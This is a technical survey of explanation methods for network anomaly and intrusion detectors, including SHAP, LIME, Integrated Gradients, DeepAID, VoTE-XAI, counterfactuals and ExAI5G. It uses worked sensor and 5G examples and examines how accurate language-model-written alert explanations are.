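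The sensor's four scores can serve as LIME's sample. If the engineer sets $\sigma$ so that each feature switched off halves a copy's weight, the fitted line gives 0.55 to the packet rate and 0.37 to the ports, with a starting value of −0.16. With equal weights, the coefficients are 0.48 and 0.30, as in SHAP, but the starting value is −0.08, so the line predicts 0.70 for an alert that scored 0.80. The coefficients change with $\sigma$, and the traffic provides no basis for choosing it. Lundberg and Lee object more generally that LIME's weights are rules of thumb, so its explanations can fail to add up to the score or can violate consistency.

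Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge the more basic limit that no straight line may describe the model faithfully if it curves sharply even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well the line fits the altered copies and showing the user the result. In the example, an analyst would then learn that the line gives an ordinary sensor flow an anomaly score of −0.16, while the detector gives it 0.02, which would be a good reason to suspect an interaction.

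Like Kernel SHAP, LIME needs only a model's inputs and outputs. Engineers can also use it before deployment to find out whether a model has learned the wrong thing. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94 percent accuracy on held-out posts. The explanation showed that the classifier relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. An engineer could use LIME to find the same fault in an intrusion detector that relies on the network addresses of a test lab.

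### Integrated Gradients

Gradients are a quick way to score a neural network's input features because training software already computes them. They measure how fast the output changes as each input changes. A large gradient for the packet rate seems to show that the packet rate matters.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, showed with a small example why the gradient method fails. A function rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the method gives the input no credit, although the input caused the entire rise. The same problem occurs when an anomaly score levels off near its maximum during a flood. A little more or less traffic barely changes the score, so every gradient is close to zero.

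Their remedy adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the two scores. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5 percent of the exact value. They recommend checking that the attributions add up to the score difference and using more steps if they do not.

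For the sensor, let $r$ and $p$ be the packet rate and the port count, scaled so that 0 is the normal value and 1 is the observed one. A detector that gives the four scores in the table could be

$$F = 0.02 + 0.28r + 0.10p + 0.40rp$$

Along the straight line, $r$ and $p$ both equal $\alpha$. The gradient for the packet rate is $0.28 + 0.40\alpha$, which averages 0.48, and the gradient for the ports averages 0.30. These averages match the SHAP scores.

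If the last term is changed to $0.40rp^2$, all four scores in the table stay the same, so the Shapley values do too. Integrated Gradients, however, now gives 0.41 to the packet rate and 0.37 to the ports, because the ports' gradient grows faster along the line. SHAP with a single reference row depends only on the detector's scores for the combinations of normal and observed values, whereas Integrated Gradients depends on how the detector behaves between those values.

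Sundararajan and colleagues give a sharper example, a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs. With a baseline of zero and inputs of 1 and 3, Integrated Gradients gives the first input all the credit because it limits the output, while the Shapley method splits the credit equally. They call the preference for either result somewhat subjective, which seems right. They also argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its family to treat interchangeable inputs equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to the earlier paper's uniqueness claims, and it provides four new sets of conditions that do single out Integrated Gradients. Another set singles out SHAP. An engineer can therefore find a proof in favour of either method, but the proofs do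 not show which one suits an analyst.

Integrated Gradients needs a model with usable gradients, which rules out random forests and XGBoost because their output changes in steps and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The method also needs a good baseline input to compare against. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that scores close to zero and carries no signal, such as a black image for an object-recognition model. Network traffic has no obvious equivalent. A row of zeros describes a flow with no packets and no duration, which a detector may well score as highly anomalous, so an ordinary flow from the same kind of device is probably a safer choice.

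The table sets out how the methods differ on the sensor's alert:

| Method | Access to the detector | Point of comparison | Main assumption | Packet rate / ports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | Send rows, read scores | Background data | Features vary independently | 0.48 / 0.30 |
| LIME | Send rows, read scores | Altered copies, weighted by distance | The detector is nearly linear close to the alert | 0.55 / 0.37 |
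| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | One baseline row | The baseline is neutral and the output changes smoothly | 0.48 / 0.30 or 0.41 / 0.37 |

All of them rank the packet rate above the ports here. A different point of comparison can reverse that order.

### The same alert against a busy gateway

So far, the background data has come from ordinary sensor traffic. Suppose the engineer instead takes it from a busy gateway, a device that collects and forwards readings from many sensors. The gateway's usual packet rate equals the rate in the alert, but its usual number of ports is as low as a sensor's.

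Replacing the observed packet rate with the gateway's normal one now has no effect on the score, which is 0.80 with the observed ports and 0.30 with the ports at their normal value. The packet rate therefore gets a share of 0 and the ports get 0.50. Only the explanation has changed, since the flow, the detector and the score of 0.80 are the same as before.

Both explanations are correct, but one compares this flow with a normal sensor flow and the other compares it with a normal gateway flow. An analyst who sees only a bar chart cannot tell which comparison it shows. If the alert concerns a sensor, the gateway comparison is misleading because it suggests that a sensor sending at a gateway's speed is normal.

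When background data comes from a mixed network and the software averages over its rows one by one, each feature's share is also an average over those rows. With half the rows from sensors and half from gateways, the packet rate gets 0.24 and the ports get 0.40, so the ports now come first. The order flips once gateways supply more than about 26 percent of the rows. A mobile operator that samples background data at random from all its IoT traffic could easily pass that point without meaning to, especially if gateways produce far more flows than sensors do.

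Using separate background data for each type of device would avoid most of this, provided the mobile operator knows each device's type. The background data also has to stay current. If it predates a firmware update that changed how all the meters behave, the update will affect the explanation of every later meter alert. Logic-based explanations, such as those of VoTE-XAI, avoid the issue because they do not use background data.

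The background set can also be too small. Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, tested their method on 5,000 artificial anomalies whose correct explanations they knew. Seven of the explanations lacked a feature, and enlarging the background set corrected all seven. They left how to choose the set to future work.

### When the error lands on the wrong feature

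The methods so far work for any model that outputs one score. An autoencoder trained only on normal traffic seems not to need them, because its reconstruction error already breaks down by feature. For the hijacked meter with the features (0.90, 0.10, 0.60) and the autoencoder's copy (0.05, 0.28, 0.08), the packet rate supplies about 70 percent of the error, the duration 26 percent and the packet size 3 percent. An analyst could read off the feature with the largest share.

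The answer is sensible in that example. But an autoencoder reconstructs each feature using information from the others, so an abnormal value in one feature can distort the reconstruction of another.

An experiment by Antwarg and colleagues shows this clearly. They built autoencoders by hand for data in which one feature is always the sum of two others. In traffic terms, the features might be bytes sent, bytes received and total bytes. Suppose a normal flow has 0.35 sent, 0.24 received and a total of 0.59, and something changes the total to 0.10. Here are three autoencoders that copy every normal flow perfectly:

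| How the autoencoder works | Copy of (0.35, 0.24, 0.10) | Feature with the error |
|---|---|---|
| Computes the total from sent and received | (0.35, 0.24, 0.59) | Total |
| Computes received from total and sent | (0.35, −0.25, 0.10) | Received |
| Computes sent from total and received | (−0.14, 0.24, 0.10) | Sent |

All three raise the same alert, with an error of 0.49 on one feature, but only the first puts that error on the feature that changed. On real data, training determines which of these solutions a network resembles, and the engineer has little control over it.

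The problem also occurs outside artificial networks. Takeishi (2019), in *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, used principal component analysis on the specifications of cars sold in 2004. The data had 11 features, with 300 cars for training and 87 for testing. Takeishi replaced each feature of each test car, one at a time, with that feature's highest value in the test set, for a total of 957 trials. In one trial, the altered feature was the car's weight, but engine size had the largest error. The two features rise together in the training data, so an unusually heavy car produces a large error on engine size even when its engine is ordinary.

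### Explaining the reconstruction error

Takeishi's solution was to compute Shapley values for the total reconstruction error. The value of a set $S$ of known features is the expected error of the whole row, given those features:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e(x)\mid x_S\big]$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $e(x)$ is the sum of the squared errors. Takeishi did not assume that the features are independent, since a detector of this kind works precisely because they are not. Principal component analysis has a version based on probability, which gives an exact formula for the missing features given the known ones. In the car trials, the Shapley values picked out the altered feature more often than the raw errors did.

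The three byte-counting autoencoders show why it is better to explain the total error. Their errors fall on different features, but their total error is always $(\text{sent} + \text{received} - \text{total})^2$, which is 0.24 for the altered flow. Compared with a normal flow of 0.50 sent, 0.40 received and 0.90 in total, the altered flow has the same Shapley shares for all three autoencoders, with 0.39 for total bytes, −0.07 for bytes sent and −0.08 for bytes received.

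The shares still depend on which normal flow is used for comparison. If it is a quiet flow with 0.05 sent, 0.05 received and a total of 0.10, the altered total gets a share of 0 because it matches exactly, while sent and received get 0.15 and 0.09. When an alert comes from a broken relationship between features, it may be impossible to tell from the data which feature is at fault.

Antwarg and colleagues also tried explaining the total error, but in most cases the features with the highest SHAP values were those with the largest errors. They therefore chose another approach that gives the analyst more context. For the hijacked meter, the software would rank the features by error and keep the top ones until they cover a set share of the total, such as 80 percent. This would select the packet rate and the duration. Kernel SHAP would then explain the copied value of each, showing which other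 features led the autoencoder to output a packet rate of 0.05 when the real one was 0.90. Features that pushed the copy away from the real value count as contributing to the anomaly, and those that pulled it closer count as offsetting it.

An analyst would see, for example, that the packet size led the autoencoder to predict a quiet meter. This is more informative than a list of errors because it shows the basis for the prediction, but it does not always identify the feature responsible for the anomaly. In the test with 5,000 artificial anomalies, Antwarg and colleagues counted an explanation as correct if it named all the features in the broken relationship, even if it did not single out the one they had altered.

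The evidence from users comes from a car manufacturer that was checking warranty claims. The detector checked 15,000 claims with 1,000 features each, and domain experts received the 114 most anomalous, with explanations in coloured tables. In more than 85 percent of these, the top one to three features explained why the claim was unusual. Four experts said in interviews that the explanations showed them where to start, especially in complicated cases, and that they needed about a day to get used to the tables. The study had no comparison group without explanations, and reviewing warranty claims is slower work than handling alerts in a SOC.

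### DeepAID and the nearest normal example

*DeepAID* (Han, Wang et al., 2021) argues that explanation methods designed for classifiers poorly suit detectors trained only on normal data, because these detectors never learn what an attack looks like.

DeepAID therefore searches for a normal reference. Starting from the anomaly, it looks for a similar input that the detector would accept and then reports the differences that matter most. The reference need not be a flow that anyone recorded, since the search constructs it. In simplified form, the task is to find a row $z$ that differs from the alert $x$ in as few features as possible while its score stays under the threshold:

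$$\min_z \;\|z - x\|_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad e(z) \le \tau$$

where $\|z-x\|_0$ counts the features that differ. The search uses the network's gradients, so DeepAID needs access to the model.

The altered flow has 0.35 sent, 0.24 received and a total of 0.10. If the threshold on the summed squared error is 0.01, raising only the total to 0.49 makes the flow acceptable. Changing only the bytes sent or only the bytes received does not, because setting either one to zero still leaves a gap between the parts and the total, of 0.14 for bytes sent and 0.25 for bytes received. The analyst would read that the detector would have passed this flow if its total had been at least 0.49, which is easier to check against other records than a list of shares.

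The reference is normal only according to the detector's classification, so if the detector classifies some kinds of malicious traffic as normal, the search could return a malicious example as the reference. Several references may also be equally close, and the analyst might see only one.

Han and colleagues tested DeepAID on three existing detectors. Kitsune detects network intrusions with a group of autoencoders that read over 100 statistics for each packet. DeepLog reads sequences of system log entries and predicts the next one. GLGV examines a graph of who logged in where to find intruders moving between computers. DeepAID outperformed earlier methods on fidelity, stability, speed and robustness, but an independent comparison would carry more weight because Han and colleagues designed DeepAID. Their reasoning about why classifiers and anomaly detectors need different explanations is more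 persuasive and does not depend on these results.

### Alerts that depend on earlier traffic

Another difficulty is that an alert can depend on earlier events. DeepLog, for example, classifies a log entry based on the entries before it. Detectors for network traffic often work similarly, either because the model has a memory or because features such as Kitsune's summarise recent packets. On a 5G core, one request to delete a data session is routine, but two hundred in a minute are alarming, even though the last may look exactly like the first. An explanation that covers only the latest message would not show what was unusual.

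A simple solution is to treat each feature of every earlier message as an additional input. A detector that reads the last 100 messages with 20 features each then has 2,000 inputs, many of which depend on one another. Replacing them independently produces even more impossible cases than before, such as a request to delete a session that no earlier message had opened.

Feng Wei and colleagues published xNIDS in 2023 to explain alerts from deep-learning detectors. It samples variations of both the current input and the recent history, and it keeps related features grouped together. It then uses the explanation to propose rules for blocking the attack. In their tests on four detectors, it did better than earlier explanation methods. Its use of history is probably the most valuable part for a mobile operator facing a flood of session deletions.

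### Explanations in published detectors

Most published systems use simpler tools. *Explainable Intrusion and Anomaly Detection for IoT Sensor Networks* (Ahmed, Muhammad and Choi, 2026) combines an autoencoder trained on normal traffic with a second neural network that sorts the anomalies into attack types, and explains the system with SHAP and LIME. The system was 98.20 percent accurate on CIC-IDS2017, a general network traffic dataset, and 91.01 percent accurate on Edge-IIoTset, which covers more than ten kinds of IoT device and 14 attacks. It often confused similar attacks in Edge-IIoTset, such as backdoors and ransomware.

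A two-stage system needs an explanation for each stage. Feature shares for the second network show why it classified an anomaly as ransomware, but they don't explain why the autoencoder flagged the traffic as abnormal. Ahmed and colleagues also used SHAP rankings to confirm their choice of features. This can show that the selected features influence the model, but not that the discarded ones were useless, because SHAP cannot score a feature the model never received.

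In another example from Varol and Karakaya's review, Khan and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to tell legitimate radio transmitters from malicious ones by small flaws in their signals, with 99.84 percent accuracy. LIME explained the network's decisions using features such as carrier frequency offset (how far a transmitter strays from its intended frequency) and amplitude mismatch. A radio engineer could use this explanation, but most SOC analysts probably could not. The features would be the problem, since an attribution method can only name features that the model uses.

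Korba and colleagues (2025) come closer to strict anomaly detection. They used recordings of IoT malware to compare six methods that learn normal traffic, and used LIME for the explanations. The best method, a one-class support vector machine, draws a boundary around normal data. It caught 99.99 percent of malicious packets and wrongly flagged 1.53 percent of harmless ones. Kalakoti and colleagues (2025) applied SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients to a neural network that detects botnet traffic from IoT devices. The network separated attacks from harmless traffic with 99.9 percent accuracy and identified the exact type of attack with 94.89 percent accuracy.

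Fewer studies apply feature scores to 5G. *Explainable-AI for DoS Attacks Detection in 5G Network Using Deep Learning Models* (2024), a conference paper, used LIME to identify which features led to detections of denial-of-service attacks. Its random forest reached a recall of 99.98 percent, and its neural network, which reads sequences in both directions, reached 98.02 percent. The simpler model's higher recall weakens the usual argument that security needs deep learning and must therefore accept black boxes.

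*Explainable artificial intelligence for intrusion detection in IoT networks* (Sharma, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) is the most cited of the 48 studies in Varol and Karakaya's review. It uses LIME and SHAP to explain a deep neural network on two public datasets, neither of which consists of IoT traffic. Varol and Karakaya list the network's accuracy as 99.3 percent on one dataset and 80 percent on the other. About one in five explanations on the second dataset is therefore for a wrong verdict, and the feature shares don't show which ones.

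Two reviews published in 2026 counted how often researchers use each method. Varol and Karakaya found that 44 of their 48 studies implemented some form of explanation:

| Method | Studies |
|---|---|
| SHAP without LIME | 22 |
| SHAP and LIME together | 16 |
| LIME without SHAP | 4 |
| Other methods | 2 |

SHAP appears in 38 of the 44 studies (86 percent) and LIME in 20 (45 percent), while two studies use neither. The sample is selective because the review included only studies of lightweight detection from journals in the upper half of a citation ranking.

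Ogunseyi, Thiyagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Analysis of Explainable Deep Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for IoT Networks*, examined 129 deep-learning studies from 2018 to 2025. They report that, among explanation methods, SHAP and LIME account for 98 percent, while saliency maps, which display plain gradients, and Integrated Gradients account for 1 percent each. Their wording could mean that SHAP and LIME account for 98 percent each, but the figures add up to 100 only if that is their combined share.

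Given those percentages, almost none of the studies can have used methods like DeepAID and xNIDS. This may be partly because few of them used the kind of detector that DeepAID explains. Ogunseyi and colleagues counted only nine autoencoders among the 129.

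## How are a detector's decisions turned into rules and sentences?

An analyst with a list of feature scores still has to work out which condition set off the alert and how to describe it to a colleague. Some researchers add a step that does part of this work by turning the detector's behaviour into rules, such as "if the flow sends over 100 packets per second to more than 50 ports, it is a scan", or into a few sentences of plain language. This step usually relies on a second model, which can make mistakes even when the detector is right.

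### ExAI5G, step by step

Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven (2026), in *ExAI5G*, built a system that produces feature scores, rules and sentences for the same alert. They recorded the traffic on their own 5G testbed, with 1,753,454 records for training and 194,829 for testing. Each record has 29 features that describe a packet and its connection. The system works in four stages:

1. A Transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, learns to sort records into nine classes (harmless traffic and eight attacks).
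2. Integrated Gradients scores the features behind a verdict.
3. A decision tree learns to imitate the Transformer, and each path through the tree becomes a rule.
4. A language model receives the predicted class, the matching rule and the five highest-scoring features, and writes three or four bullet points.

The detector is a supervised classifier, so it is anomaly-based only in the loose sense. Sheikhi and colleagues rescale every feature to an average of zero, so the Integrated Gradients baseline, a row of zeros, represents the average training record. Because about a quarter of the training records are attacks, the scores compare an alert with a mix of harmless and flood traffic.

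The tree in the third stage is a surrogate model. Its training labels are the Transformer's predictions, whether or not they are correct, because its purpose is to show how the Transformer decides. Sheikhi and colleagues limited the tree to four questions in a row, which allows at most $2^4 = 16$ paths, and the finished tree uses all 16.

### Fidelity and the rare attacks

The usual measure of a surrogate is its fidelity, the share of records on which the surrogate $g$ and the detector $f$ give the same class:

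$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[g(x_i) = f(x_i)\big]$$

The 16 rules reach 99.72 percent on the test data, which leaves about 546 disagreements. The six rare attack types together have only 583 test records, so the rules could disagree on most of those records and still reach that score. The right-hand column below is calculated from the precision and recall that Sheikhi and colleagues report for each class.

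| Rare attack | Test records | Records the Transformer put in this class |
|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropping | 392 | 576 |
| Man in the middle | 75 | 71 |
| SQL injection | 53 | 45 |
| Brute force | 32 | 42 |
| Unauthorised data access | 23 | 23 |
| Device spoofing | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 583 | 764 |

The Transformer caught 531 of the 583 rare attacks, so 546 disagreements would be enough for the rules to miss all 531. That pattern of errors would be unusual, but a more ordinary failure would easily fit the score. A tree with a rule for eavesdropping but none for the other five rare types would miss 188 records and could still reach a fidelity of 99.90 percent. A tree that never predicted a rare attack could reach 99.61 percent.

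The tree probably misses many of them. Sheikhi and colleagues also trained an ordinary baseline decision tree of the same depth on the true classes, and its macro-F1 was 0.487. If it was nearly perfect on the three common classes, its average F1 on the six rare ones was only about 0.23. The surrogate learned from different labels and might do better, but it also has only 16 paths. Fidelity for each class would settle the question, but Sheikhi and colleagues give only the overall figure.

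They also suggest that the eight most-used rules are enough for efficient deployment because they cover over 99 percent of the test records. But one percent of the test set is 1,948 records, more than three times the number of rare attack records combined. An engineer who kept only those eight rules could easily discard the ones that describe the rare attacks.

### Is there a trade-off between accuracy and readability?

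Sheikhi and colleagues compared their Transformer with six other models:

| Model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.989 |
| LightGBM | 0.980 |
| CatBoost | 0.970 |
| XGBoost | 0.966 |
| Simple neural network | 0.887 |
| Transformer | 0.854 |
| Decision tree, four questions deep | 0.487 |

Every model except the small tree beat the Transformer. Sheikhi and colleagues describe the gap to the random forest as a slight difference and a necessary price for full interpretability. But the Transformer's F1 averages 0.78 on the six rare attacks, and the random forest's must be about 0.98 if it was nearly perfect on the common classes. (The baselines' scores come from validation data and the Transformer's appears to come from the test data, so the comparison is not exact.)

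A Transformer is as much a black box as a random forest. ExAI5G is readable because of its surrogate tree, which needs only the detector's predictions, so a tree could imitate a random forest in the same way. Integrated Gradients could not score the forest's features, but SHAP has a fast version for tree ensembles. An engineer who chose the random forest would keep all the explanations that matter here and miss far fewer rare attacks.

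The table shows a trade-off between the random forest and the small tree. A mobile operator that ran the 16 rules in place of the detector would have a system that anyone could read, but it would probably miss more attacks. Using the rules only to describe a stronger detector avoids this problem, but the description can be wrong.

Deep networks may still be worth using despite their opacity for other inputs, such as long sequences of signalling messages, or where there are no labelled attacks to train on. *HiFi-XAI* (Awasthi, Vediya and colleagues, 2026) cites work that converts an autoencoder into a list of rules for which traffic to allow. But for tables of flow features with labelled attacks, there seems to be little reason to accept a less accurate deep network.

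### Explanations with a guarantee

With a tree ensemble, an engineer can do without the surrogate. VoTE-XAI, the logic-based method that Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani compared with SHAP, works on the detector itself and proves each explanation. An explanation $E$ is a set of features with their observed values $c_i$. It is valid if those values force the verdict $d$ whatever the other features are:

$$\forall x:\ \bigwedge_{(x_i,c_i)\in E}(x_i=c_i)\implies f(x)=d$$

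It is minimal if no smaller part of it would do the same:

$$\forall A\subsetneq E:\ \neg\Big(\forall x:\ \bigwedge_{(x_i,c_i)\in A}(x_i=c_i)\implies f(x)=d\Big)$$

The method starts with all the features in the explanation and tries to remove them one at a time. It removes a feature if the detector's decision stays the same for every possible value of that feature and those already removed, and otherwise keeps it. There are too many values to test separately, so the software passes whole ranges of values through the trees at once and computes which outputs are possible.

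Suppose a detector has three small decision trees and raises an alert when at least two vote for an attack. The first votes for an attack if the packet rate is above 100 per second, the second if the flow reaches more than 50 ports, and the third if the mean packet size is below 80 bytes. A flow with 200 packets per second, 150 ports and 60-byte packets gets all three votes. If the software lets the packet rate vary, the other two votes still force the alert, so the explanation can omit it. Letting the port count or the packet size vary as well would leave only one certain vote, so both must stay. The explanation is "150 ports and 60-byte packets".

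If the software had started with the ports, the explanation would have been "200 packets per second and 60-byte packets". Both explanations are correct, and so is a third. An analyst who sees only one of them might conclude that the feature missing from it played no part in the alert. VoTE-XAI can list all the minimal explanations, but then the analyst has more to read. A minimal explanation may also not be the shortest, since another explanation of the same alert may have fewer features.

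The guarantee covers every combination of feature values, including those no real flow could have, so an explanation may keep a feature only to rule out such combinations. It applies to the detector's decision, not to whether that decision is correct, so a false alert on a harmless burst gets an explanation as rigorous as one for a real flood.

VoTE-XAI works only on tree ensembles. A tree compares each feature with a limited number of thresholds, which makes the possible outputs manageable to compute. VoTE-XAI could therefore explain the random forest that outscored ExAI5G's Transformer, but not the Transformer itself.

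### What would have to change

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have made the detector pass the flow. In the three-tree example, lowering the packet rate to 100 and the number of ports to 50 would be enough, and so would correcting any other two features. DeepAID's search for the nearest normal example applies the same idea to detectors trained on normal traffic.

Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2025), in *Tabular Diffusion based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection*, argue that counterfactuals are easier to act on than feature scores because they include values. They tested several methods on 1,000 attacks from each of three general network datasets. The table shows the average number of features that four of the methods changed and, in brackets, the share of attacks for which each method found a change that worked.

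| Method | UNSW-NB15 (34 features) | CIC-DDoS-2019 (32 features) | CIC-IDS-2017 (49 features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 6.5 (0%) | 6.3 (0%) | 32.9 (0%) |
| DiCE | 33.2 (99%) | 3.8 (4%) | 3.6 (100%) |
| VCNet | 34.0 (97%) | 20.2 (97%) | 30.0 (93%) |
| TabDiff, distilled | 17.9 (100%) | 16.3 (99%) | 30.7 (100%) |

Wachter, an early and simple method used in other fields for decisions such as loans, failed completely. DiCE, which relies on random changes, gave short, valid answers on only one dataset. Galwaduge and Samarabandu's own method, TabDiff, adds noise to the attack's row, then removes the noise in small steps while steering the row towards what the classifier labels harmless. It nearly always succeeded, but it changed between half and two-thirds of the features, and a list of 31 changes is hardly easier to read than a list of SHAP scores.

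The changes in a counterfactual can also be impossible. Galwaduge and Samarabandu give five counterfactuals for one attack flow that consisted of two packets of 581 bytes. In two of them, the harmless version has a single packet, a maximum packet length of zero and a total of 77,926 bytes. No network could produce that flow, so an analyst could learn nothing from the comparison.

They then trained decision trees to separate attacks from their counterfactuals, which gave rules that apply to a whole type of attack. They say in the abstract that these rules can filter out attacks, but they left testing them as filters to future work.

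*Federated Temporal Attention Intelligence for Cyber-Resilient IoMT* (2026), which describes a detector for medical devices, gives much shorter counterfactuals. One example changes 4 of 61 features to turn a flooding attack into normal traffic, and another changes 5 of 16 for a ransomware flow. One of the ransomware changes is from a half-open connection to a completed one, which an analyst can check in other logs. The paper treats the small number of changes as confirmation that the detector relies on genuine attack signatures. Two examples cannot confirm that, and a detector that relied on a few accidental features would also have short counterfactuals.

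An attacker who obtained a counterfactual could also use it to avoid detection, for example by sending traffic more slowly or to fewer ports. Sheikhi and colleagues acknowledge that their 16 rules carry the same risk, but they have not yet measured it. A mobile operator would need to protect explanations as carefully as it protects the detector.

### High, low and 519 seconds

The last stage of ExAI5G puts the result into words. For this, Sheikhi and colleagues used four open language models with 8 to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In the prompt, they instruct the model to describe a feature's value as "high", "large", "elevated" or "a key indicator" if the feature's attribution is positive, and as "low", "small", "absent" or "not a concern" if it is negative.

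The sign of an attribution shows whether a feature pushed the detector towards or away from its verdict, not whether the feature's value is large. For example, very small packets can be strong evidence of a scan, but a model instructed to describe features with positive attributions as large would have to call those packets large.

The confusion appears in the published examples. In one harmless record, the time since the start of the connection was 519.37 seconds. Gemma 3, Phi-4 and Qwen 2.5 called this value low, while Llama 3.1 called it high and mentioned the connection's long duration. The prompt includes no normal value against which the models could judge it. In an explanation of an attack, Qwen described a TCP window of 64 bytes as large. The window is the amount of data a device is ready to receive, and it is commonly tens of thousands of bytes.

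Sheikhi and colleagues checked the sentences for faithfulness with a program that compares words such as "high" and "low" with the sign of the attribution. A model therefore scores better for calling 519 seconds low than for calling it high. The four models scored between 0.91 and 0.99, which mostly shows how well they followed the instruction.

Some sentences also got the direction of a feature's influence wrong. Gemma wrote that the 519 seconds contributed to the harmless verdict, "as indicated by its negative attribution score", although a negative score means the feature counted against that verdict. Phi-4 made the same mistake in an attack explanation that Sheikhi and colleagues present as a high-quality example.

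To measure usefulness, they had a larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, rate how actionable each explanation was from 1 to 5. The model was given only the text, so it could not check whether the text was true. Two security experts, one with over ten years of experience and one with five to ten, then rated 20 explanations, five from each model.

| Model that wrote the text | Usefulness, rated by a language model | Usefulness, rated by two experts | Faithfulness, rated by two experts |
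|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Phi-4 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 3.3 |

The experts rated the explanations lower than the language model did, and they ranked Phi-4 first instead of Qwen. Sheikhi and colleagues sensibly conclude that people should stay involved in judging explanations, but the experts' ratings also have limits. The survey page showed which model wrote each text. It left out the attributions, so the experts could judge only whether an explanation sounded faithful. Some of the 20 texts explained harmless traffic, which no analyst would need to read about. With two experts and five texts per model, most of the differences could easily be chance.

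### Larger language models make fewer mistakes

The best evidence on stronger models comes from research outside security. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, asked five models to turn SHAP scores into explanations of unfavourable decisions about loans, promotions, school classes and law school places. They gave each model the average value among successful applicants, which ExAI5G's prompt lacks. Another model then extracted the claims from each text, and a program compared them with the real scores. This is how often each model gave the correct direction of a feature's influence:

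| Model | Correct direction |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% |
| Mistral Large | 89.7% |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.2% |

In 86 percent of the errors, the model presented a feature that favoured the applicant as a reason for the rejection. The two small models did this with over half of the favourable features, compared with 3 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When all three top features pointed towards a student passing, two of the Mistral models invented problems, such as past difficulties for students who had never failed a class. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these statements plausible falsehoods.

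In a SOC, this kind of error would do the most harm on false alerts. When a harmless flow barely crosses the threshold, some of its features usually count against an attack, and the analyst needs to see them. A small model would probably present them as further reasons for alarm. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) audits one such explanation from a credit-risk system and finds that three of its four checkable claims reversed the direction of the evidence.

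Checking a text before anyone reads it also helps. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) had one language model write an explanation and another extract each feature's rank, direction and value from it. A simple program compared these with the SHAP table and sent any errors back for correction. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, 30 of 100 texts were unfaithful at first, 6 after one round of correction and 3 after two. Adding another model to give more detailed correction advice left 9 unfaithful texts, so the simpler set-up worked better.

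A mobile operator could use the same check for alerts, since it needs only the feature scores and the text. But a text that matches the SHAP table perfectly can still be wrong if the table, or the background data used to compute it, is flawed.

*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) tests models on a related task, explaining attack activity. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the explanations from 1 to 5 against the known facts of each attack, with instructions to reward details such as the names of malicious files. GPT-5 scored between 4.0 and 5.0 depending on the task, and Gemini 2.5 Pro between 3.4 and 4.4. This is a better test than ExAI5G's because the judge had the facts. However, it covered only malicious activity, so it doesn't show how the models would explain a false alert.

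Stating the normal value in the sentence would prevent the error with 519 seconds. *A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (2026) gives a sample alert for a camera whose connection attempts had risen sharply and whose "destination diversity exceeded its baseline". An analyst can check this because the baseline is the camera's own past behaviour. This is still a proposal, and nobody has built the component that would write such sentences.

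### Sentences that name an attack

Feature names mean little to many analysts, even when the sentences about them are accurate. Several systems therefore use a language model trained or prompted to name the attack and suggest a response.

HiFi-XAI, by Awasthi and colleagues, starts with a variant of SHAP that tries to avoid impossible combinations of feature values. For each alert, it finds similar flows in the training data, fits a statistical model to them, and draws replacement values from that model instead of from general background data. According to the published algorithm, the draws do not depend on the features that keep their observed values, so the software can still combine values that do not belong together, though the mismatch should be smaller than in ordinary SHAP. The flows most similar to an attack are also often attacks of the same kind, in which case the alert is no longer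 compared with normal traffic.

Awasthi and colleagues tested their feature ranking by removing the top features and measuring the drop in recall, the share of attacks caught. On CICIoT2023, removing the top 30 features lowered a random forest's recall from 0.96 to about 0.33. The drop was only 0.01 with features that SHAP had chosen for another random forest. This suggests that their ranking finds features the detector depends on, but 30 is almost two-thirds of the dataset's 46 features, and an analyst would read perhaps the top five.

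A small language model, Gemma 2B, then writes the explanation. Awasthi and colleagues trained it further on 10,000 incident descriptions that they had generated automatically. One of its two published outputs attributes an alert to data theft by "a low-and-slow approach". The other describes "Denial-of-Service (DoS) or reconnaissance scan", which are different attacks that call for different responses. Neither output includes any values from the alert, so an analyst would have nothing to check.

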